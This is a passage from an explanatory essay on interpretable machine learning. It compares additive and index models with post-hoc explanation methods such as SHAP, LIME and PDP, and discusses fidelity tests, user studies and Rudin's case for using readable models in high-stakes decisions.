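Each stage combines several networks, so the second stage can produce many curves. Chen and colleagues group these curves by the features they use. They ignore weights with magnitudes below a threshold, which they recommend setting between 0.15 and 0.3, and add together the curves that have the same remaining features. For example, curves with weights of (0.9, 0.9, 0.01) and (0.9, −0.9, 0.05) both count as curves of x1 and x2, and their sum is one interaction.

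For the running example, the first stage would learn x1 and x2², and the second would learn parabolas that add up to 2·x1·x3. It would no longer matter which of the many pairs of parabolas training found, because they all give the same surface. The analyst would plot that surface as a heat map, as for a GA2M.

The AxNN can model interactions among more than two features. One test function had eight terms, including products of three and four features. The better of two AxNN versions had a mean squared error of 0.0011, compared with 0.0115 for XGBoost, 0.0197 for an ordinary neural network and 0.166 for a random forest. The function was smooth, which suits networks better than trees. On a million real mortgages, XGBoost did slightly better than the AxNN, with an AUC of 0.852 compared with 0.847.

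The AxNN's grouping of features was less reliable than its predictions. The test function contained the products x4·x5·x6 and x5·x6·x7, and the AxNN merged them into one interaction of four features. A higher threshold would have listed x4, x5 and x6 separately, so the groups an analyst sees depend partly on a threshold chosen after training. In another test function, the AxNN missed two weak interactions between pairs of features.

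### The return to single features and pairs

Other successors do not use weighted sums. The neural additive model, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2020, is in effect an xNN in which each sum contains a single feature. Each feature therefore has a unique curve, unless the features are strongly related, but the model includes no interactions.

*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) adds subnetworks for selected pairs of features, which makes it a GA2M built from neural networks instead of trees. Sudjianto had helped design the original xNN, and the three researchers had spent the previous year improving it. They stopped using weighted sums because people can rarely say what a weighted combination of features means in practice, whereas each feature means something by itself. They accept that an index model, which uses weighted sums, can fit mathematically complex functions better.

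GAMI-Net trains the single-feature curves first, ranks pairs with FAST, fits surfaces for at most 20 of them by default, and finally adjusts all the terms together. Three rules keep the model readable:

- Sparsity. After each of the first two stages, the software adds the terms one at a time, largest first, and drops those that hardly improve predictions on held-out data.
- Heredity. A pair is eligible only if at least one of its features has kept its own curve.
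- Marginal clarity. Training penalises any overlap between a surface and the curves of its features, which it measures by the absolute average of their product.

The heredity rule allows the pair x1 and x3 in the running example because x1 has a main effect. If f were 2·x1·x3 alone, neither feature would have a main effect, and the rule would exclude the only term in the function. Yang and colleagues found that the rule made no significant difference to accuracy in their tests, and they cite evidence that pure interactions are uncommon in published experiments.

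The clarity penalty is weaker than purification. It is zero for the correct split of f, where x1 has its own curve and the surface is 2·x1·x3. It is also zero if the curve for x1 is zero everywhere and the surface is 2·x1·x3 + x1, because the product of the curve and the surface is then zero. Fitting the curves first makes this outcome unlikely, but surfaces sometimes still include a smaller part of a main effect. In the mortgage data of Hu and colleagues, GAMI-Net's surfaces contained part of the main effect of the forecast horizon, the time between the latest loan data and the date of the prediction.

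Yang and colleagues compared GAMI-Net with an EBM on a simulated function of 100 features, of which six mattered. With 10,000 cases, GAMI-Net kept exactly the six true curves and two true pairs. The EBM kept all 100 curves and the 20 pairs it was allowed, and the true terms made up only about 80% of the total importance. On 20 real datasets, neither method was consistently more accurate. Yang and colleagues expect GAMI-Net to do better when the true effects are smooth, and an EBM to do better when they jump.

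Hu and colleagues' later tests support a similar conclusion. In their largest simulation with three-way interactions and correlated features, GAMI-Net's error was 0.335, less than half the EBM's. With sine-shaped interactions, its error was 0.445, close to the EBM's 0.461 and well above GAMI-Lin-T's 0.271, because GAMI-Net, like the EBM, relies on FAST. On the mortgage data, its AUC was 0.850, slightly below the EBM's.

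Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), who work in the Wells Fargo group that designed the xNN, give two reasons for preferring terms for single features and pairs of features. Most practitioners already know main effects and interactions from linear models, and low-order terms capture most of the structure in many applications with tabular data. In *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, they call this preference a reversal of the trend towards very complex models.

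### Models in use in 2025 and 2026

*Efficient First-Order Methods for Estimating Generalized Additive Index Models* (2026) tests new ways to fit index models on simulated data. To measure how well a method recovers the true weights, the paper tries every order of the curves and every choice of signs and keeps the best match, since neither the order nor the signs change the model.

But when researchers propose a new readable model, they now mostly compare it with additive models of single features and pairs. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) uses EBMs and neural additive models as baselines. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, compare their design with the EBM and four kinds of neural network, all of which limit interactions in advance, typically to one or two features. The xNN is not on their list. (These comparisons are evidence about research, and companies may use a different mix of models.)

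Both papers try to overcome the limits of pairwise interactions. *Neural Additive Experts* draws one plot per feature, with a band around the curve that shows how far interactions can move the feature's contribution. These plots are quicker to inspect than a separate surface for every pair of features, but the band alone does not show which features are responsible.

Park and colleagues return to sums of many features, but only inside the model. Each building block of SCAN applies a simple step-like curve to every feature, then takes a weighted sum of the results and passes it through another curve. Training concentrates the weights on a few features, and the software deletes the negligible ones. It then groups the blocks that use the same features and converts the model into main effects and interactions, using the averaging conditions that make the functional decomposition unique. This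 takes a few seconds for 100 features.

SCAN does not need a limit on the number of features in an interaction, and Park and colleagues have applied it to 12,502 gene measurements from breast cancer patients. The reader does not have to interpret a weighted sum, but terms with three or more features are still hard to draw.

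## How well the explanations reproduce the model and help people

A partial dependence plot (PDP) or a LIME surrogate can misrepresent the model, unlike the terms of a GA2M or an xNN. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. People may still fail to understand an explanation with high fidelity, so researchers also run experiments to test whether explanations help people.

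Many of these tests include SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. If a case's feature values are revealed one at a time, the expected prediction changes at each step, and SHAP credits the change to the feature just revealed. The credit depends on the order, so a feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the running example, f(x) = x1 + x2² + 2·x1·x3 with independent features, the prediction for the case (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 1.25 and the average prediction is 1. The SHAP values are 0.75 for x1, −0.75 for x2 and 0.25 for x3, which add up to the difference of 0.25. Each value includes the feature's main effect, and the interaction of 0.5 between x1 and x3 is split equally between them. The number of orders grows very fast with the number of features,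 so Kernel SHAP, which works for any model, estimates the values from a sample of feature subsets.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to predict the model's output from it. Selbæk and Hammer turn this idea into a test. For PDP and ALE, they read each feature's centred curve at the case's value, add up the readings, and add a constant. SHAP and LIME give numbers for single cases instead of curves, so these need an extra step:

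1. Explain many training cases and collect each feature's contributions. For LIME, a contribution is the feature's coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean.
2. Sort the cases into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the contributions in each bin.
3. Join the averages to form a curve, then add up the curves as for PDP.

They scored the rebuilt predictions by R² on held-out cases, where 1 means a perfect match with the model and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The tests covered 13 real datasets of 270 to 8,192 rows and 9 simulated designs. On each, they trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (which, like neural networks, can produce smooth predictions), using 20 different splits of the data.

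The table gives averages over the real datasets. "Rescaled" means the researchers also fitted one weight per curve to stretch or shrink it. The last column gives each predictor's AUC on the eight datasets with two classes, measured without rescaling and against the real outcome instead of the model's output. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | R² against the model | R², rescaled | AUC on the outcome |
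|---|---|---|---|
| The complex model | | | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly | | | 0.900 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted directly | | | 0.883 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

To check that the scores depend on the content of the explanations, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights along each curve. Every method's R² then fell below zero.

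SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 datasets, and its lead is statistically significant. But the lead shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018 after rescaling, so most of it comes from the size of the curves rather than their shape. An analyst who uses PDPs to see whether risk rises or falls with age therefore loses less by not using SHAP than the first column suggests. The difference between PDP and ALE could easily be due to chance.

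LIME gains the most from rescaling because its curves are too flat. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to LIME's ridge penalty. The wide default kernel probably contributes too, because it flattens curved effects. When 17 columns that don't affect f are added to the running example, LIME's coefficients without binning give a curve of about 0.16·x2² for x2, instead of x2². The rebuilt predictor has an R² of 0.23. Rescaling only the x2 curve raises R² to 0.43, the highest any additive predictor can reach in this example.

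The curves from SHAP and PDP predict the real outcome almost as well as an additive model trained directly on the data. A plain linear model predicts it better than the curves from ALE and LIME do.

### Why the ranking depends on correlation

When features are independent, the PDP curves add up to the best additive approximation of the model, so no other method can do better except by chance. Selbæk and Hammer simulated five designs with independent features, and SHAP scored slightly lower than PDP on all five, by 0.005 on average. In theory the two methods give the same curves here, but SHAP's curves contain extra noise because they are averages of case-by-case contributions.

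Correlation can reverse the order, as it does in the running example when x1 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8. The PDP for x3 is still flat. The SHAP value of x3 for a single case is x1·x3 − 0.8, and its average among real cases with x3 = v is 0.8·(v² − 1), a parabola. The SHAP curve for x1 gains a similar parabola. Together the two curves capture much of the interaction, because x1 and x3 tend to have the same sign and their product then resembles a square. The SHAP curves reproduce 95% of the variance in the predictions, compared with 31% for the PDP curves and 97% for the best possible additive predictor.

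ALE and SHAP give the same curves in this example, so it cannot explain why ALE did worse than SHAP on the real datasets. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without testing it, that ALE benefits from avoiding unrealistic cases but does worse when features interact.

Their simulations also show that the damage to PDPs depends on the model. At a correlation of 0.85 between all features, PDP curves reproduced the two kinds of tree ensemble well, with R² of 0.885 and 0.905, but R² was only 0.541 for neural networks and 0.623 for support vector machines. This may be because a tree's prediction for an impossible case cannot go beyond the values in its leaves, whereas a smooth model can extrapolate to extreme values. Rescaling the curves brought R² to between 0.80 and 0.95 for all four models.

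### Limits of the test

The researchers removed one real dataset, magic_telescope, from the study. For one support vector machine trained on it, the predictions rebuilt from PDPs were so much worse than a constant prediction that this one result dominated every average. They acknowledge that their theory predicts exactly this kind of failure. Keeping the dataset would have lowered the average for PDPs.

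The test also puts LIME at a disadvantage, because LIME describes one case at a time and averaging its contributions over cases removes what is specific to each. In the running example, LIME can find that x3 raises one prediction and lowers another, but the averaged curve for x3 is flat. Selbæk and Hammer also tried blending the surrogates of nearby cases, which keeps more of the local information, but this scored only 0.463.

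Because the test adds up single-feature curves, it cannot measure how well a method shows interactions, so it does not evaluate individual conditional expectation plots or two-feature plots. It also does not measure readability, so an explanation that spread small effects over 40 features could score well and be useless to a reader.

Some other measures of explanation quality have worse problems. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the curves, then counted how often each measure gave the original a better score. Their own measure did so 97% of the time. Faithfulness correlation, the best of the established measures, did so 98% of the time. It replaces random sets of features with their averages and checks whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. Another measure, infidelity, gave the original a better score than the shuffled version only 35%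 of the time. Two measures that favor explanations concentrated on few features gave the original a better score about a third of the time. A benchmark that used these measures could rank a wrong explanation above a correct one.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 32 datasets to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes features, and finds that the quality of the explanations is not always correlated with the model's predictive performance.

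### Models whose contributions are known

A rebuilt predictor can be accurate even if it attributes effects to the wrong features, because errors in different curves can cancel. A stricter test compares each contribution with its true value, which requires a model whose contributions are known. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) uses models that are sums of terms, some of which contain several features.

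An explanation that gives one number per feature cannot be compared directly with a model term that uses two features, so Carmichael and Scheirer compare groups. In the running example, x1 appears both alone and with x3, so they would compare the explanation's total for x1 and x3 with the total of the terms x1 and 2·x1·x3, and compare x2 separately.

The first test used 2,000 randomly generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 independent features. Every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions, and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best and produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, compared with 82% for PDP and 39% for LIME. LIME often failed because it sampled inputs for which the formula is undefined, such as a negative number inside a logarithm. LIME's average error therefore covers mostly simpler formulas.

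They then trained additive models on real data, with either smooth splines or small neural networks as the terms. The error below is the cosine distance between the true and explained contributions, which is 0 if they are in the same proportions, 1 if unrelated and 2 if opposite.

| Data | Type of term | PDP | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Splines | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 |
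| Boston house prices | Networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Florida defendants | Splines | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Florida defendants | Networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home credit | Splines | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home credit | Networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 |

These numbers probably exaggerate SHAP's advantage. SHAP values are differences from an average, so Carmichael and Scheirer added the true average of each term back to them before the comparison. For PDP, they describe using the raw height of each curve, which includes the average prediction as well as the feature's own effect. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the running example, the raw heights of 1.5, 0.25 and 1 add up to 2.75 because they count the average three times instead of once. The centred curves plus the average prediction give 0.75.

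A PDP is otherwise exact for a model without interactions, so much of the PDP error in the table may come from these extra averages. They would not mislead someone looking at the shape of a curve. LIME's errors are more serious. In the housing model with network terms, one feature was based on the share of Black residents in a neighbourhood. LIME recovered little more than the average contribution of this feature and missed how the contribution varied, while SHAP matched it closely. Someone using LIME to check that model for racial bias could have missed the pattern.

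*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), an earlier version of the study, looks at each method's worst explanation of a housing model. In these explanations, PDP and LIME both gave several terms the wrong sign. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that in high-stakes uses, an explanation method is only as useful as its worst explanation. They also point out that such tests can expose a bad method but cannot prove that a method is faithful for every model.

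### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Nobody knows the true contribution of each feature in a real model, so analysts often run several methods and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used LIME, SHAP or similar methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as a disagreement if two methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they did not expect the numbers to match.

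Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on slopes. For a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on credit data with 20 features and strongest on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank. On images divided into patches, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

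Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the case (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the running example, LIME at its default width and without binning gives x2 a coefficient of 0.37, while its SHAP value is −0.75. Most of the interviewed data scientists would call this a disagreement because the signs differ. Both signs are right because LIME's coefficient estimates a slope, while the SHAP value is a contribution to the prediction. An analyst who knows which of these quantities matters does not have to decide which method is right.

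Other disagreements come from sampling noise. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used LIME and Kernel SHAP to explain the same 120 predictions of a random forest several times each. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. The comparison was unequal, since each SHAP explanation averaged 1,500 feature subsets over 40 background rows, while each LIME explanation used 5,000 samples. Krishna and colleagues drew samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement they found.

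Patel also rounded people's ages to the midpoints of a few wide bins before giving them to the model. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bins, the class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed by more than it varies between repeated runs. Two teams using the same model and method could therefore get different explanations if they prepared the data differently.

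Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. They often gave reasons unrelated to the specific explanation, such as the theory behind a method or how recent it was. About a third of the reasons were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when an explanation is meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model.

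Of the 14 participants who had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two used a measure such as fidelity. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training. This would spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

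### Predicting what a model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output for new cases. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations improve this ability, using LIME and four other methods. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version of the test, each student went through four stages:

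1. Study 16 cases with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. Predict the model's output for new cases.
3. Study the original 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the model's output for the same new cases as before.

In the other version, students saw a case and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output after a change to the case. The researchers balanced the cases between correct and incorrect model predictions, so students could not succeed just by guessing the true answer.

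On census data about income, students predicted the model's output correctly about 71% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

The result for income is encouraging but uncertain, because it rests on 179 responses from a few students and is the only clear gain among ten combinations of method and dataset. If no method had any effect, at least one of ten independent tests would still look this strong about 13% of the time. A combined explanation that included LIME's output raised accuracy on the same data by only 0.3 points, perhaps because it gave students too much to read.

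Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate the explanations, but the ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. This matters for studies that rely on satisfaction, such as *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), which had ten novices and ten experts interpret PDPs, SHAP values and another measure of feature importance in a no-code program. It set out to measure the program's usability and people's satisfaction with the explanations. High satisfaction would not show that the participants had read the plots correctly.

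Krishna and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, including two developers of InterpretML, which found that even data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models.

### Finding errors and avoiding over-trust

In the wolf and husky experiment, LIME helped students notice that a classifier was relying on snow. But showing people how a model works can make them worse at a different task, finding a single wrong prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, the simplest additive model, in which each feature's curve is a straight line.

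The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. All four versions gave the same predictions for the apartments in the test, so any difference between those groups came from the presentation. For each apartment, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

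People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow their model more closely than other groups did. Doing so would have helped them, because the model's estimates were more accurate than their own. People who saw coefficients were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions. A second experiment, with lower prices typical of the whole United States, had similar results.

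Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out that these apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than such participants had in the first two experiments. Both findings fit the explanation and suggest ways to present a model without hiding how it works.

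The participants were members of the public, and experts may cope better with detail. But the models had at most eight coefficients, whereas a GA2M can have dozens of curves and heat maps. It could therefore distract readers more, especially if they see every term at once instead of the few largest for a given case.

Over-trust is hard to measure because following a model more often is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong. A test therefore has to separate these cases and include a comparison group without explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes this comparison in an audit of SHAP-style explanations, where analysts review cases with and without them. The audit measures accuracy, confidence and time, so it can detect explanations that raise confidence without improving decisions.

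*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results separately for correct and incorrect advice from an AI system, though its explanations were written in ordinary language instead of plots or coefficients. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance, so there was no sign that explanations helped them recognise bad advice.

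## Whether to explain a complex model or build a readable one

Researchers who test fidelity take the complex model as given. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, questions whether anyone should use such a model for decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit. The argument has three premises:

- No post-hoc explanation matches its model everywhere.
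- High-stakes decisions need an account that does.
- On tabular data with meaningful features, readable models are about as accurate as complex ones.

If all three hold, organisations should make these decisions with readable models, which show exactly how they reach their predictions, with little or no loss of accuracy. Rudin prefers very small models, such as short lists of rules, but also counts additive models as readable.

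### Whether an explanation can match its model

Rudin defends the premise about fidelity by arguing that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a copy of it, and if people could read that copy, the organisation could use it to make the predictions and discard the original. An explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

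The running example, f(x) = x1 + x2² + 2·x1·x3, shows how much an explanation can leave out. When the features are independent, its PDPs are identical to those of the simpler model x1 + x2², so a reader can't tell from the plots which model they describe.

An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, however. A PDP correctly shows an average, and misleads only readers who assume the effect is the same in every case. Rudin suggests calling such methods "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and so concedes that they can be accurate as summaries.

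A more serious problem is that a surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might not use race, only features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history. A surrogate that used race could then still predict the scores fairly well.

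An exact explanation of a complex model is possible in principle, but it can be as hard to read as the model. The premise is therefore safest when limited to the claim that no explanation short enough to read can exactly match a model that is too complicated to read.

### Whether high-stakes decisions need an exact account

Rudin wants an exact account partly because judges and doctors often know things that are not in the data. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. They could see the omission in a readable model.

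Another reason to build a readable model is human error in data entry. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of a typing mistake, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. But this favors models with few features, since a GA2M with 130 features would have the same problem.

The main objection to building a readable model is that accuracy may matter more than readability. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and others that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average health outcomes, even if it is opaque. The paper adds that readable models cannot adequately represent many real problems.

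Accuracy on held-out records does not guarantee better outcomes. The neural networks in the pneumonia study were accurate on such records, yet hospitals that relied on them might have sent asthmatic patients home. In a project Rudin describes to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. But interpretable results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

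This reply is strong when nobody has tested the model in practice, but it would be much weaker if a randomised trial had shown that patients did better with the opaque model.

In *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models*, Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2023) argue that an explanation for legal purposes should focus on how much each attribute of a person influenced the decision. They therefore prefer an explanation system separate from the model. They are right that a person contesting one decision may not need an account of the whole model. But a GA2M also shows how much each attribute contributed, and the figures it shows are the ones it added up to make its prediction.

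### Accuracy against boosted trees

Rudin's evidence on accuracy includes a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO, which told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models performed as well as the black boxes on the competition's data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

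Recent comparisons with boosted trees mostly support the premise. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares six tuned classifiers on 24 real datasets. The table shows five of the classifiers. LightGBM, like XGBoost, is an ensemble of boosted trees. RuleFit adds up short rules taken from trees, and IAIML-R, Krishnamoorthy's method, adds up patterns with at most two conditions.

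| Model | Mean AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 leaves |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 rules and linear terms |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 140 patterns and features |

The EBM matched XGBoost, and the two compact models came within 0.01 of the best.

*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, is less favourable to EBMs. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a head-to-head comparison. On one leaderboard, after tuning and averaging several versions of each model, the EBM was rated 1292, XGBoost 1446 and LightGBM 1532. These ratings imply that XGBoost beats the EBM on about 71% of datasets and LightGBM beats it on about 80%.

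Elo counts wins regardless of their margin. The same leaderboard reports how much the error would fall, on average, if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. This is 14.4% for the EBM and 9.1% for XGBoost, so the EBM loses often, but usually by a modest amount.

Readable models have had mixed results against XGBoost on datasets with numerical outcomes. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a readable model that extends additive models. CALM matched or beat XGBoost on 6 of 10 classification datasets but on only 3 of 14 with numerical outcomes. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an EBM ranked above XGBoost on another collection of datasets with numerical outcomes.

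Readable models also differ in accuracy and training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. For numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the most accurate. Methods that aim for very sparse models took significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that the extra time is justified when the stakes are high, because a flawed model is more expensive than an analyst's time.

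### Accuracy against tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are now more accurate than boosted trees on many tables. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables. The user gives it the training rows of a new table, and it predicts outcomes for new rows without further training.

*TabAbax* (2026) includes an October 2026 leaderboard for 98 classification datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3.5 has an Elo rating of 1,377, compared with 1,169 for CatBoost (another kind of boosted trees) and 1,109 for XGBoost, so it beats CatBoost on roughly 77% of datasets and XGBoost on 82%. Using the best method for each dataset would give 13% less error than using TabPFN-3.5 for all of them, and 23% less than using XGBoost.

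The leaderboard does not include an EBM, and ratings from different benchmarks are not comparable. But an EBM that only matched XGBoost would do worse than TabPFN-3.5 on most of these datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a similar gap on TabArena's 51 datasets. The foundation model EXAONE-Tabular has a rating of 1,747 there with default settings, while a tuned CatBoost has 1,382.

The advantage also holds in lending. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the earlier model TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. It also did better on 6 of 7 datasets about how much lenders lose after a default.

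These results weaken Rudin's theoretical reason for expecting accurate readable models. Rudin argues that when a dataset allows a large and varied set of almost equally accurate models, known as the Rashomon effect, the set probably contains a readable one. Rudin suggests using boosted trees as the benchmark for accuracy. If a more accurate foundation model becomes the benchmark instead, fewer models qualify as almost equally accurate, and the readable ones may be among those excluded.

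On many tabular datasets, a readable model is still about as accurate as a complex one, but an organisation has to check this on its own data. A lender can estimate how much a small loss of accuracy would cost in bad loans and decide whether an exact explanation of the model is worth that much.

### Images and language

Models like GA2M and xNN are less accurate than complex models on images and language. The same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so one curve per pixel would be neither accurate nor informative.

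Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that networks for images can be partly readable. One design compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. So far, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A reader can follow the final sum, but a deep network still computes each similarity, and the matched pictures do not show why two heads get a high similarity score.

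No additive model can replace the language model in a chatbot, so people who want to know why a language model gave a particular answer still need post-hoc methods such as ContextCite.

### A readable model with 4,456 terms

Accuracy and readability can also conflict within a GA2M. Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M to predict hospital readmission on data from 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823 others. Its AUC was 0.7833, almost the same as the 0.7835 of the boosting method LogitBoost. A random forest reached 0.7671 and logistic regression 0.7523.

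The model has 4,456 terms, about 500 of which are pairs. An expert who spent one minute on each plot would need 74 hours to read them all. Leaving out the pairs would remove about 500 heat maps and lower the AUC only to 0.7795, but thousands of curves would remain.

The lists for individual patients show only the top six terms. The model predicted a 93% chance that one patient would return to the hospital within 30 days. The four largest terms for this patient were for counts of earlier hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. The other two were for large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug.

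The six displayed terms add up to 1.49 in log-odds. The average risk of 8.9% corresponds to log-odds of −2.3, and this patient's predicted risk of 93% corresponds to 2.6, so the full model raised the patient's score by about 4.9. The six terms account for only about 30% of that increase. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain a prediction, and estimate that fewer than 100 usually matter for one patient.

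Each number in the list is exact, which is an advantage over LIME. But the list leaves out most of the calculation, so Rudin's criticism of incomplete explanations applies to it too. Rudin points out that some large rule-based models can still give a short explanation for each case. A large additive model usually cannot, because every term contributes to every prediction.

Krishnamoorthy's counts raise the same issue, since the EBM had more parts to inspect than XGBoost. The comparison exaggerates how hard the EBM is to read, because its 2,278 cells form a limited number of plots, unlike XGBoost's leaves. But plots can also be too irregular to interpret, as Koike complains.

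### Models that the examiner cannot replace

Rudin's advice is for people who can choose the model. A defendant, a journalist or a regulator usually has to examine a model that somebody else built. COMPAS, for example, is hard to read mainly because the company keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it.

What outsiders can do depends on their access:

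- With only a record of past scores, they can fit a surrogate, as ProPublica did. This can show patterns in the scores, but not which features the model uses.
- If they can submit new cases, they can change one feature at a time, draw PDPs or use LIME. An effect of race in such a test would be much better evidence that the model uses race, provided that the other inputs stay the same.
- With the model itself, they can inspect its structure or apply methods designed for that kind of model.

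Post-hoc methods are therefore necessary for outside examination, even if Rudin is right about which model an organisation should build.

Rudin proposes regulation to address secret models. One rule would forbid organisations to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make them report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The ban would require a definition of "equally well". If any measurable difference counted, a lender could keep using a foundation model because of its small advantage. The reporting rule avoids this problem because readers can judge from the figures whether the difference justifies the loss of readability.

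### A test for borderline cases

The division between post-hoc explanations and readable models is less clear for some methods. A useful test is whether someone with only the plots and a new case's feature values can work out the exact prediction by reading the plots and adding up the numbers. If they can, the plots themselves make the prediction, and the model counts as readable.

The test gives clear answers in cases where the name of the method does not:

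- A GA2M or xNN trained to imitate another model. If a bank keeps using the original model, the imitation is a surrogate and fails the test. If the bank retires the original and lets the imitation decide, the same plots pass. The wind-farm controller described earlier passes, because the EBM replaced the neural network that it had learned to imitate.
- A PDP of an additive model. The plot returns the model's own curve plus a constant, on the scale where the terms add up. After correcting for the constants, a full set of these PDPs passes, although a post-hoc procedure drew them.
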